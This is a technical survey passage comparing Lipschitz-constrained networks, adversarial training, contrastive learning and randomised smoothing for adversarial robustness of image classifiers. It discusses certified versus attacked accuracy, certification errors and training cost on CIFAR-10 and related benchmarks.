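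A test can also apply the perturbation budget in the wrong units. Many networks first subtract the average pixel value from each colour channel and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 after this step corresponds to only 2/255 in the original pixels, so an attack that applies the usual budget to the rescaled picture is four times too weak. Khan and colleagues avoid this by converting each picture back to pixel values before attacking it.

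### What can go wrong with a certificate

The Lipschitz certificates that Brau and colleagues describe are computed without searching for adversarial examples, so gradient masking or too few attack steps can't inflate them. The same is true of certificates from other methods. For one certified MNIST network, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy under attack from the reported 96.38% to 93.96%, but the certified accuracy stayed at 93.32%.

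But errors in the calculation can make certified radii too large. Leaving out the factor √2 makes every radius 41% too large. Leaving out the rescaling of the pixels is worse. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies distances by 4, so a 1-Lipschitz network that receives the rescaled picture is 4-Lipschitz in the original pixels. If the calculation ignores the rescaling, the radii are four times as large as they should be.

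Numerical error can also make the Lipschitz bound too low, for example when the power method underestimates a spectral norm or a layer truncates an infinite series. Ordinary rounding error is usually far smaller than the margins, but it can change the result for an image whose margin barely meets the threshold. Rounding the margin down and the Lipschitz bound up guards against this.

Attacks can reveal errors in certification code. If an attack changes the decision on a picture within its certified radius, the certificate is wrong, however strong the theory behind it. If the attack finds nothing, the code may still contain an error, because a weak attack can miss the adversarial example that would prove the certificate false.

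## Direct comparisons under matched conditions

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert list three ways to make classifiers robust: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks. They train only smoothed and Lipschitz networks and attack neither, so their results don't show whether Lipschitz constraints or adversarial training works better. That comparison requires testing adversarially trained and Lipschitz networks with the same attack, which Chiron and colleagues did as part of their work on LiST, the method that chooses the Lipschitz constant by calibration.

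### One attack on both kinds of network

Chiron and colleagues trained every network, each a version of ResNet-18, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the same optimiser. They then tested the networks using AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.5. The accuracies in the table are averages over three training runs. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. CAAT is a variant of adversarial training from research on attacks against a network's confidence.

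| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, l2, 0.5 | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.95% | 0.28% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | 71% |
| CAAT | 88.83% | 58.08% | 65% |
| Lipschitz, L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 75% |
| Lipschitz, L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 66% |
| Lipschitz, L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 54% |
| Lipschitz, L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 48% |
| Lipschitz, L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 37% |
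| LiST, no offset | 86.59% | 43.29% | 50% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 69% |

The most accurate Lipschitz network under attack, LiST with an offset of 3, is 8.8 points behind PGD training under attack and 10.1 points behind on clean images. The network with L = 32 nearly matches PGD training on clean images, where it is 0.3 points behind, but is 20.0 points behind under attack. For every Lipschitz network in the table, at least one of the two adversarially trained networks is more accurate both on clean images and under attack.

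The network with L = 1 keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack than any other, but it classifies only 63% of the unperturbed pictures correctly, and those are probably the easier ones. Loosening the constraint raises clean accuracy, but the additional pictures the network gets right are much easier to attack.

The 8.8-point gap is too large to be random variation between runs, since the standard deviation is about 0.15 for both networks. But both scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, so the ranking isn't proven. A stronger attack would reverse it only if it lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by almost nine points more than LiST's.

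The networks still differ in architecture and training length. The adversarially trained networks are standard ResNet-18s. The Lipschitz versions use orthogonal convolutions and GroupSort activations, and replace batch normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean without rescaling. They also trained for about 2,200 epochs, compared with 200 for PGD training, so too little training is unlikely to explain their shortfall.

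More seriously, the paper doesn't state the norm and budget used in PGD training. If these were l2 and 0.5, the network was trained on exactly the perturbations used in the test. If they were different, the baseline is weaker than it could be. A stronger baseline may exist, because Croce and Hein measured 69.24% at this budget for a network trained against l2 perturbations, although that network may have been larger. LiST might also do somewhat better with another offset, since the table includes only two. Chiron and colleagues wanted a network with good accuracy, robustness and calibration at once, and weren't trying to beat adversarial training. LiST's calibration error of about 1% is far below the 7.67% of PGD training.

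### Looser comparisons

*OTAD* (2024) compares its Lipschitz classifier, also called OTAD, with adversarial training and earlier Lipschitz networks. OTAD trains a ResNet with a penalty on how much its blocks change their inputs, then stores the features of all training pictures. For a new picture, it finds a few of the nearest training pictures, usually 5 or 10, and solves an optimisation problem to get a feature vector. This vector must fit the neighbours' features without exceeding a limit on how much the map from pictures to features may stretch distances. If no such vector exists, OTAD loosens the limit and tries again. An ordinary head then classifies the vector.

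One of its two protocols trains the adversarial networks against l-infinity perturbations but tests them with l2 attacks. This measures their robustness to a type of attack they weren't trained on, rather than how they compare with Lipschitz networks when both are trained for the test norm.

The attacks differ too. OTAD's solver has no ordinary gradient, so the tests use Square Attack, a gradient-free search on the Carlini-Wagner objective, and PGD with the original network's gradient in place of the solver's. The gradient-free search has a budget of 850, which is small for an image with 3,072 values. A variant of OTAD replaces the solver with a neural network, so AutoAttack can use its gradients. The paper reports that this variant remains robust, which is better evidence than the tests on the solver. The robust accuracies come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of up to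 1.6 percentage points.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) penalises the slope of the loss, but its best network also trained on adversarial examples, so the comparison mixes two families of defence. That network had an accuracy of 37.6% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, against 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its training examples were made in one attack step, where Mądry and colleagues used seven. The 8.2-point gap therefore reflects at least two differences, the penalty and the number of attack steps. According to the paper, more steps in training would probably improve its result.

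*Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (2020) compares PGD training and TRADES with L2NNN, a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, also at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. L2NNN limits sensitivity in the l2 norm, so this l-infinity test favours the other two methods. Lipschitz networks also did worse in the l2 test by Chiron and colleagues, which is fairer to them.

### How much a loose certificate can explain

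Published comparisons usually put the attacked accuracy of adversarial training beside the certified accuracy of a Lipschitz network. At a fixed budget, that difference has two parts:

adversarial training, attacked − Lipschitz, certified
= (adversarial training, attacked − Lipschitz, attacked)
+ (Lipschitz, attacked − Lipschitz, certified).

The last bracket is the gap between the same network's score under attack and its certified score. A better proof could raise the certified score by at most this amount, and possibly by less, since a stronger attack could lower the score under attack. The first bracket compares the two models under attack, so a better certificate cannot reduce it.

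*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced the SLL layer, reports AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy for its own networks on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack accuracy was higher by up to 4.5 points at a budget of 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at 255/255. At the smallest budget, therefore, very few test images withstood the attack without also being certified.

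The gap naturally tends to grow with the budget. Suppose every picture's true distance to the decision boundary is 1.3 times its certified radius. A picture is then robust but not certified at budget ε if its certified radius lies between ε/1.3 and ε. This range runs from 0.109 to 0.141 at a budget of 36/255, and from 0.77 to 1 at a budget of 1. The second range is seven times as wide, so it usually contains more pictures, even though the certificate is equally loose in both cases.

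Chiron and colleagues also report both scores, but they use a budget of 0.5 for AutoAttack and 36/255, or 0.141, for certificates. Attacked accuracy can only rise as the budget shrinks from 0.5, provided the attack works equally well, and certified accuracy can only fall as the budget grows from 0.141. Subtracting the reported certified accuracy from the reported attacked accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for the gap at any budget between the two. The table shows this minimum for networks where it is positive.

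| Network | AutoAttack at 0.5 | Certified at 0.141 | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L = 32 | 41.93% | 30.83% | 11.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, L = 128 | 32.76% | 0.77% | 32.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, LiST, no offset | 43.29% | 34.52% | 8.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, LiST, no offset | 21.30% | 10.39% | 10.9 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, LiST, no offset | 21.50% | 12.92% | 8.6 points |

The certified score is the higher of the two for the networks with L = 16 or below and for LiST with an offset of 3, so this calculation gives no information about their gaps.

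The size of the required margin helps explain why certificates fail at L = 128. Certifying a picture at 0.141 requires a margin of √2 · 128 · 0.141, or about 25.6, compared with only 0.80 at L = 4. Increasing the margin that far barely reduces cross-entropy, so training does little to push margins to that size. With two classes, a margin of 10 already gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%. Many pictures are nonetheless much further from the boundary than the certified distance.

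Even a perfect certificate would not make these networks competitive with PGD training in the test above. At a budget of 0.5, no proof could certify more than 32.76% of the pictures for the network with L = 128, or more than 53.04% for LiST with an offset of 3. The PGD-trained network withstood the attack on 61.88%. The best Lipschitz network's 8.8-point shortfall falls entirely in the first bracket, because it is the difference between two scores measured under attack.

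### What could account for the rest

By Béthune and colleagues' rescaling argument, some 1-Lipschitz network makes the same decisions as the PGD-trained one. The constraint itself therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, which must come from the layers used, the loss, or the solution that training finds.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* tests some of these possibilities on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture and changed only its loss. Their loss divides the vector of scores s by

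std(s) + t,

where std(s) is the standard deviation of the scores, and then subtracts 1 from the score of the correct class before applying cross-entropy. At t = 0, only the relative sizes of the scores matter. Scores with a spread of 0.01 give the same loss as scores a hundred times as large, so training gets no reward for using the change that the constraint permits. At t = 0.1, a spread of 0.01 becomes only 0.09 after division, while a spread of 1 becomes 0.91. The network then has to produce large differences between its scores, and under a Lipschitz constraint large differences mean large certified radii.

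| Loss setting | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The architecture can evidently learn to classify new pictures as well as an ordinary convolutional network, and it can also reach good certified accuracy, but Prach and Lampert found no value of t that achieved both. The same conflict appears in the fixed-L results.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain it either, at least on the training pictures. One of their convolutional networks certified 93% of the training pictures at 36/255 but only 62% of the test pictures. When they removed data augmentation, required a larger margin and trained for 3,000 epochs, a simple eight-layer network without convolutions certified almost every training picture even at a budget of 1, but it did much worse on test pictures at every budget. Yang and colleagues saw a similar gap after PGD training, so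 both families can fit the training set robustly but fail to generalise.

Prach and Lampert also looked for information that a robust classifier cannot use. They split the CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The components after the first 512 together contain 2% of the variance. A standard network trained on these later components alone classified 85% of test pictures correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 9%, no better than guessing. The information in these components is so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite it.

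They then removed only the middle components, keeping numbers 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072. The standard network still reached 86% accuracy, but the 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on test pictures fell from 62% with all components to 35%. The 1-Lipschitz network could still certify 65% of the training pictures, so the strong components that remained were enough to fit the training set but not to generalise well to new pictures.

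This helps explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy, but it can't explain why Lipschitz networks do worse than adversarially trained ones. An attacker can overwrite the faint components however the network was trained, so adversarially trained networks can't rely on them either.

Prach and Lampert varied the number of training images and kept computation constant by training for more epochs on smaller sets. Certified accuracy rose by about five points with each doubling of the training set. Extra computation without extra images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. After long training, networks with and without convolutions performed about equally well, whereas ordinary classifiers with and without them differ widely.

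Chiron and colleagues got a different result when they trained LiST on subsets of CIFAR-10. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised clean accuracy from 77.36% to 86.89%, but accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 41.12% to 41.51%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 37.58% to 25.78%. The calibrated L rose from 15.7 to 34.7. With more images the network could be more confident, so LiST loosened the constraint, and the extra data improved almost nothing but clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert kept their networks 1-Lipschitz and used a loss that enforces a margin, so their extra data improved the certificates.

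Neither paper isolates the cause of adversarial training's advantage. One plausible explanation is that PGD training flattens the scores only near the training images, whereas a Lipschitz network has to satisfy its limit at every possible input, including meaningless ones. Training the same Lipschitz layers with and without PGD, at the same clean accuracy, would test this more directly.

### The leaderboard figures

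The highest published scores come from much larger networks and more data than the matched test used. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported 84.86% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5, after adversarial training with generated images. The largest LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues, also trained with generated images, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 (0.424), the closest budget to 0.5 for which they report certificates.

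The difference is 29.1 points, and it would be larger if the budgets matched. LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by 12.8 points between budgets of 72/255 and 108/255. At that rate, it would be about 49% at a budget of 0.5, roughly 36 points below the adversarially trained network.

This pairing is a fair guide to what can be proved today, but it doesn't show which network is more robust. LipNeXt provides a guarantee at 0.424 for 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, while adversarial training alone provides none. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at 0.424 could lie anywhere between its certified accuracy of 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%. That range includes Wang and colleagues' figure of 84.86%, which is itself only an upper bound.

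The SLL measurements allow a rough guess at how much of the 29-point difference comes from comparing an attacked score with a certified one, and how much comes from the models. If LipNeXt's gap between attacked and certified accuracy at 108/255 were 14.1 points, the largest gap for SLL, its attacked accuracy would be about 70%, and each source would account for about half of the difference. But LipNeXt's layers preserve distances more closely than SLL's, so its gap may well be different. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 0.5 would replace this guess with a measurement.

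### The four pairings

The matched test by Chiron and colleagues includes no contrastive network, and Park and colleagues compare contrastive learning with adversarial training but include no Lipschitz network. Of the studies above, *OTAD* comes closest to bringing all three families together. Some of its versions use a network trained on a triplet loss, which has the same aim as the supervised contrastive loss, to find better neighbours for each picture. However, this network is a component of OTAD rather than a rival defence, and the paper acknowledges that PGD can disrupt the learned features and so make OTAD perform worse.

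SLAT is the fairest test of replacing most of the pixel search with latent perturbations. Kumari and colleagues tested adding a latent attack to pixel-based training. Casper and colleagues compared purely latent with purely pixel-based training, but only on unfamiliar attacks and trojans, so their result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

Results from separate papers are enough to rank contrastive learning and Lipschitz constraints, because the Lipschitz-constrained network has the higher accuracy at the larger budget. Gupta and colleagues' supervised contrastive network kept 34.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an l2 budget of 0.1. LiST with an offset of 3 has a certified accuracy of 63.06% at a budget of 0.141. At any budget between these two, the contrastive network's accuracy is at most 34.2% and LiST's is at least 63.06%, provided that both papers used the same pixel scale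 and the full test set. No later attack could reverse this ranking, which applies only to contrastive training without adversarial examples.

Differences in the table are in percentage points on CIFAR-10.

| Pairing | Best matched study | Direction and size | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input against latent | Park and Lee | PGD training leads SLAT by 4.0; AutoAttack, l-infinity 8/255 | SLAT also perturbs the input, and uses one attack step against seven |
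| Input against input plus latent | Kumari and colleagues | Adding the latent attack gains 6.9; PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | Training computation; no AutoAttack score for the control |
| Input against contrastive, no adversarial examples | Park and colleagues | PGD training leads by 38.1; AutoAttack, l-infinity 8/255 | Training stages |
| Input against input plus contrastive | Park and colleagues | Adding the contrastive loss to TRADES loses 0.1; AutoAttack, l-infinity 8/255 | Learning rate, weight penalty and number of attacks per update |
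| Input against Lipschitz | Chiron and colleagues | PGD training leads by 8.8 over the best Lipschitz network, and by 20.0 at nearly equal clean accuracy; AutoAttack, l2 0.5 | Layers and training length; budget used in PGD training not stated |
| Contrastive against Lipschitz | Gupta and colleagues with Chiron and colleagues | LiST leads by at least 28.9; l2 budgets from 0.1 to 0.141 | Network, training procedure and kind of accuracy |

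## Cost, unseen perturbations and combined methods

The networks in these comparisons needed very different amounts of computation to train. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass on a batch. PGD training with M steps takes M + 1 times as much computation, so ten-step PGD takes eleven times as much and seven-step PGD eight times, while FGSM training takes twice as much. In Park and Lee's measurements, seven-step PGD took 3.8 times as long as FGSM, close to the ratio of 4 expected from these counts.

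The number of epochs matters as much as the computation each update takes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two PGD-trained versions of a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The version trained for 240 epochs kept 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. The version trained for 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, kept 42.55%, though its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. The two also used different optimisers, so training length may not be the whole cause, but robust overfitting would produce this pattern.

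Supervised contrastive training doesn't generate adversarial examples, but it takes many epochs. Khosla and colleagues pre-trained for 350 epochs on two views of each picture, which takes about as much computation as 700 ordinary epochs. Thirty epochs of adversarial training with ten-step PGD would take about as much as 330 ordinary epochs. The contrastive loss also needs large batches, because it finds its positives and negatives only within the batch. With 1,000 equally common classes, a batch of 1,000 pictures contains on average one other picture of the anchor's class. The second stage adds little computation because it trains only a linear head.

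### The price of a Lipschitz layer

For 1-Lipschitz layers, the extra work lies mostly in converting the free parameters into constrained weights at every update. Prach and colleagues measured how many epochs of CIFAR training each layer type could complete in two hours on one A100 processor, with batches of 256 pictures:

| Layer | 1.6M weights | 6.3M weights | 25M weights | 100M weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
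| CPL | 836 | 797 | 522 | 194 |
| AOL | 837 | 763 | 367 | 83 |
| SLL | 735 | 703 | 353 | 79 |
| SOC | 371 | 336 | 201 | 77 |
| Cayley | 356 | 214 | 70 | 17 |
| BCOP (fewer weights at each size) | 127 | 125 | 94 | 24 |
| LOT | 222 | 68 | 11 | – |

CPL was slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC was about three times slower, so an update with either takes less time than an update in seven-step PGD training. For a model with 25 million weights, LOT took about 11 minutes per epoch and CPL took 14 seconds. The computation that LOT and Cayley need for each Fourier frequency grows with the cube of the number of channels, so doubling the channels increases it eightfold, while the computation for the convolution itself increases fourfold.

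A layer can need too much memory to be usable. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB, and smaller batches would not have helped, because the intermediate results of the weight conversion took up the space. Prach and colleagues made it fit by cutting LOT's ten internal iterations to two, but its accuracy was then well below that of the other layers.

A method that uses less compute per update doesn't necessarily use less over a full training run. In the matched test by Chiron and colleagues, the Lipschitz networks trained for about eleven times as many epochs as the PGD network. If PGD took ten steps per update, the extra epochs cancel all the compute saved per update, even before counting the overhead of the Lipschitz layers.

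### Checking a single picture

The weights are fixed after training, so a program can convert them once and store the result. AOL and BCOP networks then run as fast as ordinary ones, but CPL and SLL still apply two convolutions per layer, and SOC remains slower because it computes its series for each new image. The certificate adds only a subtraction and a division to the forward pass.

An adversarially trained network also classifies a picture in one forward pass, but the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks. For a CIFAR-10 picture that survives all of AutoAttack, the two versions of Auto-PGD together take 1,000 gradient steps: 100 with cross-entropy and 100 for each of the nine wrong classes. Square Attack takes up to 5,000 forward passes as well. A developer runs these attacks once, on a test set, and obtains an average. Repeating them on each new picture would be slow, and if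 they failed, that would not prove that no small perturbation could change the network's answer.

Other proofs take far more computation than the Lipschitz one. Randomised smoothing may need up to 100,000 forward passes per picture, according to Prach and colleagues. Melis and colleagues used a general verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no change within the budget alters a network's decision. Verifying their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, took about three days, ten times as long as training it.

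A fast Lipschitz certificate is of little use if its bound is wrong. Brau and colleagues describe errors that other researchers found in the original code for GloRo. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a budget of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within this distance more often than the certificates allowed. Prach and colleagues found a similar fault in the published code for the ECO layer. A 1-Lipschitz layer can't increase the spread of a batch, measured as the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. In their ECO network the spread grew from layer to layer, so at least some layers broke the constraint. Checking the spread takes almost no computation, but passing the check doesn't prove that a layer is 1-Lipschitz.

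### Other norms and larger budgets

A linear example shows why robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. Suppose two linear classifiers each give a picture a margin of 0.3. One puts a weight of 3 on a single pixel value, and the other puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 900 values. Both weight vectors have length 3, so both classifiers have an l2 safe radius of 0.1 and satisfy the same l2 Lipschitz constraints. But the absolute weights add up to 3 in the first and 90 in the second, so the l-infinity safe radii are 0.1 and 0.0033 (0.85/255) respectively.

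Most of the Lipschitz networks above have l2 certificates, which also guarantee robustness within a smaller l-infinity radius. On CIFAR-10, that radius is the l2 radius divided by √3,072. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the test images at an l2 radius of 108/255, and therefore the same share at an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255. An l-infinity radius of 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 1.74. AOL's certified accuracy is only 23.7% at an l2 radius of 1, which covers l-infinity changes up to 4.6/255. These conversions assume the worst case, so an l-infinity attack might succeed less often than they allow.

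SortNet avoids the conversion because its layers are 1-Lipschitz for l-infinity distances. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 56.94% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 67.72% and 54.84%. At 2/255, LipNeXt's converted guarantee is almost as good and its clean accuracy is 25 points higher, though it is a much larger network trained with generated images. At 8/255, constraining a Lipschitz network in the l-infinity norm clearly helps, so the other networks' weak l-infinity guarantees are not an inherent limit of Lipschitz methods.

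PGD training against l-infinity changes doesn't guarantee robustness to l2 changes, so any transfer has to be measured. The matched test can't show whether robustness transfers, because Chiron and colleagues don't state which norm they used in PGD training.

A Lipschitz network has a certificate for every radius, including those beyond its training budget, so we can calculate how its guarantees weaken as perturbations grow. AOL's certified accuracy falls by 40 points between budgets of 36/255 and 1. Adversarial training's min-max objective doesn't limit the loss outside its ball. One possible response is to train with a larger budget than the test requires. Melis and colleagues got their best certificates at 0.1 on MNIST by training with 0.2. Casper and colleagues found that brief latent training helped more than brief pixel training against unfamiliar kinds of attack, but they didn't test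 this change of norm.

### An adversarially trained teacher with interval bounds

PGD training gives high accuracy under attack but no proof of robustness, so Melis and colleagues combine it with a method that gives one in AD-CERT. Their certificate covers one picture and one l-infinity budget. It depends on tracking the range of every unit's output through the network and is not a Lipschitz certificate.

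The training method uses interval bound propagation, or IBP. Each pixel value starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. If a layer has weights W and bias b, and its inputs have interval centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs have

centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. If the lower end for the correct class exceeds the upper end for every other class, no permitted change can alter the decision.

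Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes valid intervals, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP treats the two units as independent and returns the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows with the depth of the network.

Cross-entropy on the worst ends of the intervals is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. AD-CERT mixes an IBP term with one based on PGD:

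(1 − α) · KL( teacher's prediction for x ‖ student's prediction for x′ ) + α · IBP loss.

The teacher is an adversarially trained network with frozen weights. The student has the same seven-layer architecture, and x′ is the image after a PGD attack on the student. The first term trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's prediction for the clean image. The weight α was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255. After training, a verifier with much tighter bounds than IBP produces the certificates.

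| Dataset, l-infinity budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
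| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within the time limit. This is evidence that the teachers are hard to verify, but it doesn't show that they are fragile.

On MNIST, the student's certified accuracy is 0.15 points, or 15 images, higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack. If both scores cover the same test set, the student is more robust on that set, and no stronger attack can change this. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's on clean images but only 5.3 points below under AutoAttack. The student's true robust accuracy lies within an interval less than one point wide, whereas only an upper bound is known for the teacher's.

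In the ablations, the IBP term made the network's robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student trained without it reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter slightly above its teacher's. Adding the term lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 5.2. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering α steadily raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

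The teacher contributes much less. MTL-IBP combines PGD and IBP losses without a teacher. Over three runs at 8/255, its certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, compared with 35.78% for AD-CERT, and MTL-IBP's results varied by 0.90 points. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy by only about half a point. But the student must have its own adversarial examples. When it copied the robust teacher's predictions on clean images alone, with no IBP term, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%.

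Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which makes the student match the teacher's hidden features. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher. But CC-DIST's published result is 64.60%, only half a point below AD-CERT's. The direct comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and those settings or the choice of teacher may explain much of the larger gap.

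### Contrastive features and random noise

Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022), in *RUSH*, combined contrastive pre-training with randomised smoothing and used no adversarial examples in training. Smoothing is closer to a Lipschitz constraint than it looks. Let p be the probability that a classifier chooses a class when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the picture, and let Ψ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. As Brau and colleagues explain, Ψ⁻¹(p) can then change by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, whatever the classifier. This gives a certified radius of

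(σ/2) · ( Ψ⁻¹(p of the top class) − Ψ⁻¹(p of the runner-up) ).

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. In practice the probabilities are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

By default, RUSH adds uniform noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel value, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. The method pre-trains a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, adding noise to one of the two views. It then trains a linear head on noisy pictures and classifies a new picture by a vote over 64 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pang and colleagues report 87.9% clean accuracy, 77.8% under PGD and 79.5% under AutoAttack. The PGD and AutoAttack figures are accuracies under those specific attacks, not certified accuracies. The AutoAttack figure is higher than the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached two years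 later with far more compute.

The attack was evidently too weak. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and raising the PGD steps from 20 to 80 increased accuracy from 77.5% to 78.3%. The strongest evidence is that perturbations computed on a different network reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%, well below its score when the attacker used RUSH's own gradients. Its robust accuracy in that experiment was therefore at most 62.3%. Random noise makes each gradient estimate unreliable, and the attack averaged only 64 estimates per step. The same doubt applies to RUSH's apparent robustness across norms, such as its 78.5% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.0.

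The ablation still shows which component affected the scores. "Noise afterwards" means training the head on noisy pictures and voting at test time.

| Pre-training | Noise in pre-training | Noise afterwards | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | No | No | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive | No | Yes | 87.2% | 67.8% |
| Contrastive | Yes | Yes | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Supervised | No | No | 87.6% | 0.1% |
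| Supervised | No | Yes | 65.4% | 37.6% |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | 63.6% | 51.0% |

Pang and colleagues argue that contrastive learning has a "natural robustness" because pulling two views together heuristically reduces the Lipschitz constant. The first row contradicts this for adversarial changes, since contrastive training alone left no accuracy under PGD. The rise from zero came from smoothing. Contrastive pre-training seems to help the network tolerate the noise, since the pre-trained network lost 5 points of clean accuracy while the supervised one lost 22. However, the supervised baseline was weak, with 87.6% clean accuracy compared with 92.95% for Chiron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18.

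RUSH also saves less computation than it seems to. A thousand epochs on two views take about as much computation as 2,000 ordinary epochs, which is nearly as much as 200 epochs of ten-step PGD. RUSH does save computation compared with contrastive pre-training that includes attacks, such as Adversarial Feature Alignment. Under AutoAttack, Adversarial Feature Alignment combined with TRADES only matched TRADES alone.

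### Attacking a 1-Lipschitz network during training

PGD can also supply the training pictures for a 1-Lipschitz network, since the constraint applies to the weights and the attack changes only the pixels. This should often take well under eleven times the computation of training without PGD, because the weights stay fixed during the attack and need only one conversion per update for all ten steps. For LOT and Cayley, where the conversion takes up most of the computation in larger networks, this would avoid most of the increase. SOC would benefit little, because its repeated convolutions act on the picture itself and must be rerun at every step.

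The usual loss for a Lipschitz network subtracts an offset from the margin, equal to the largest fall that the Lipschitz bound permits. The PGD loss subtracts the fall that the attack finds. At L = 1 and a budget of 36/255, the offset is 0.20. If a picture has a margin of 0.25 and PGD can lower it by only 0.12, the remaining margin is 0.05 in the offset loss and 0.13 in the PGD loss. The PGD loss therefore exerts less pressure to enlarge the margin, which may help clean accuracy and harm certificates. If the bound were tight and the attack found nearly the largest possible fall, the two losses would be almost equal.

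In the SLL networks, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy was much wider at a budget of 1 than at 36/255, so adversarial training would probably have a larger effect at the larger budget. AD-CERT's experiments with α suggest the same trade-off, though they use a different kind of bound.
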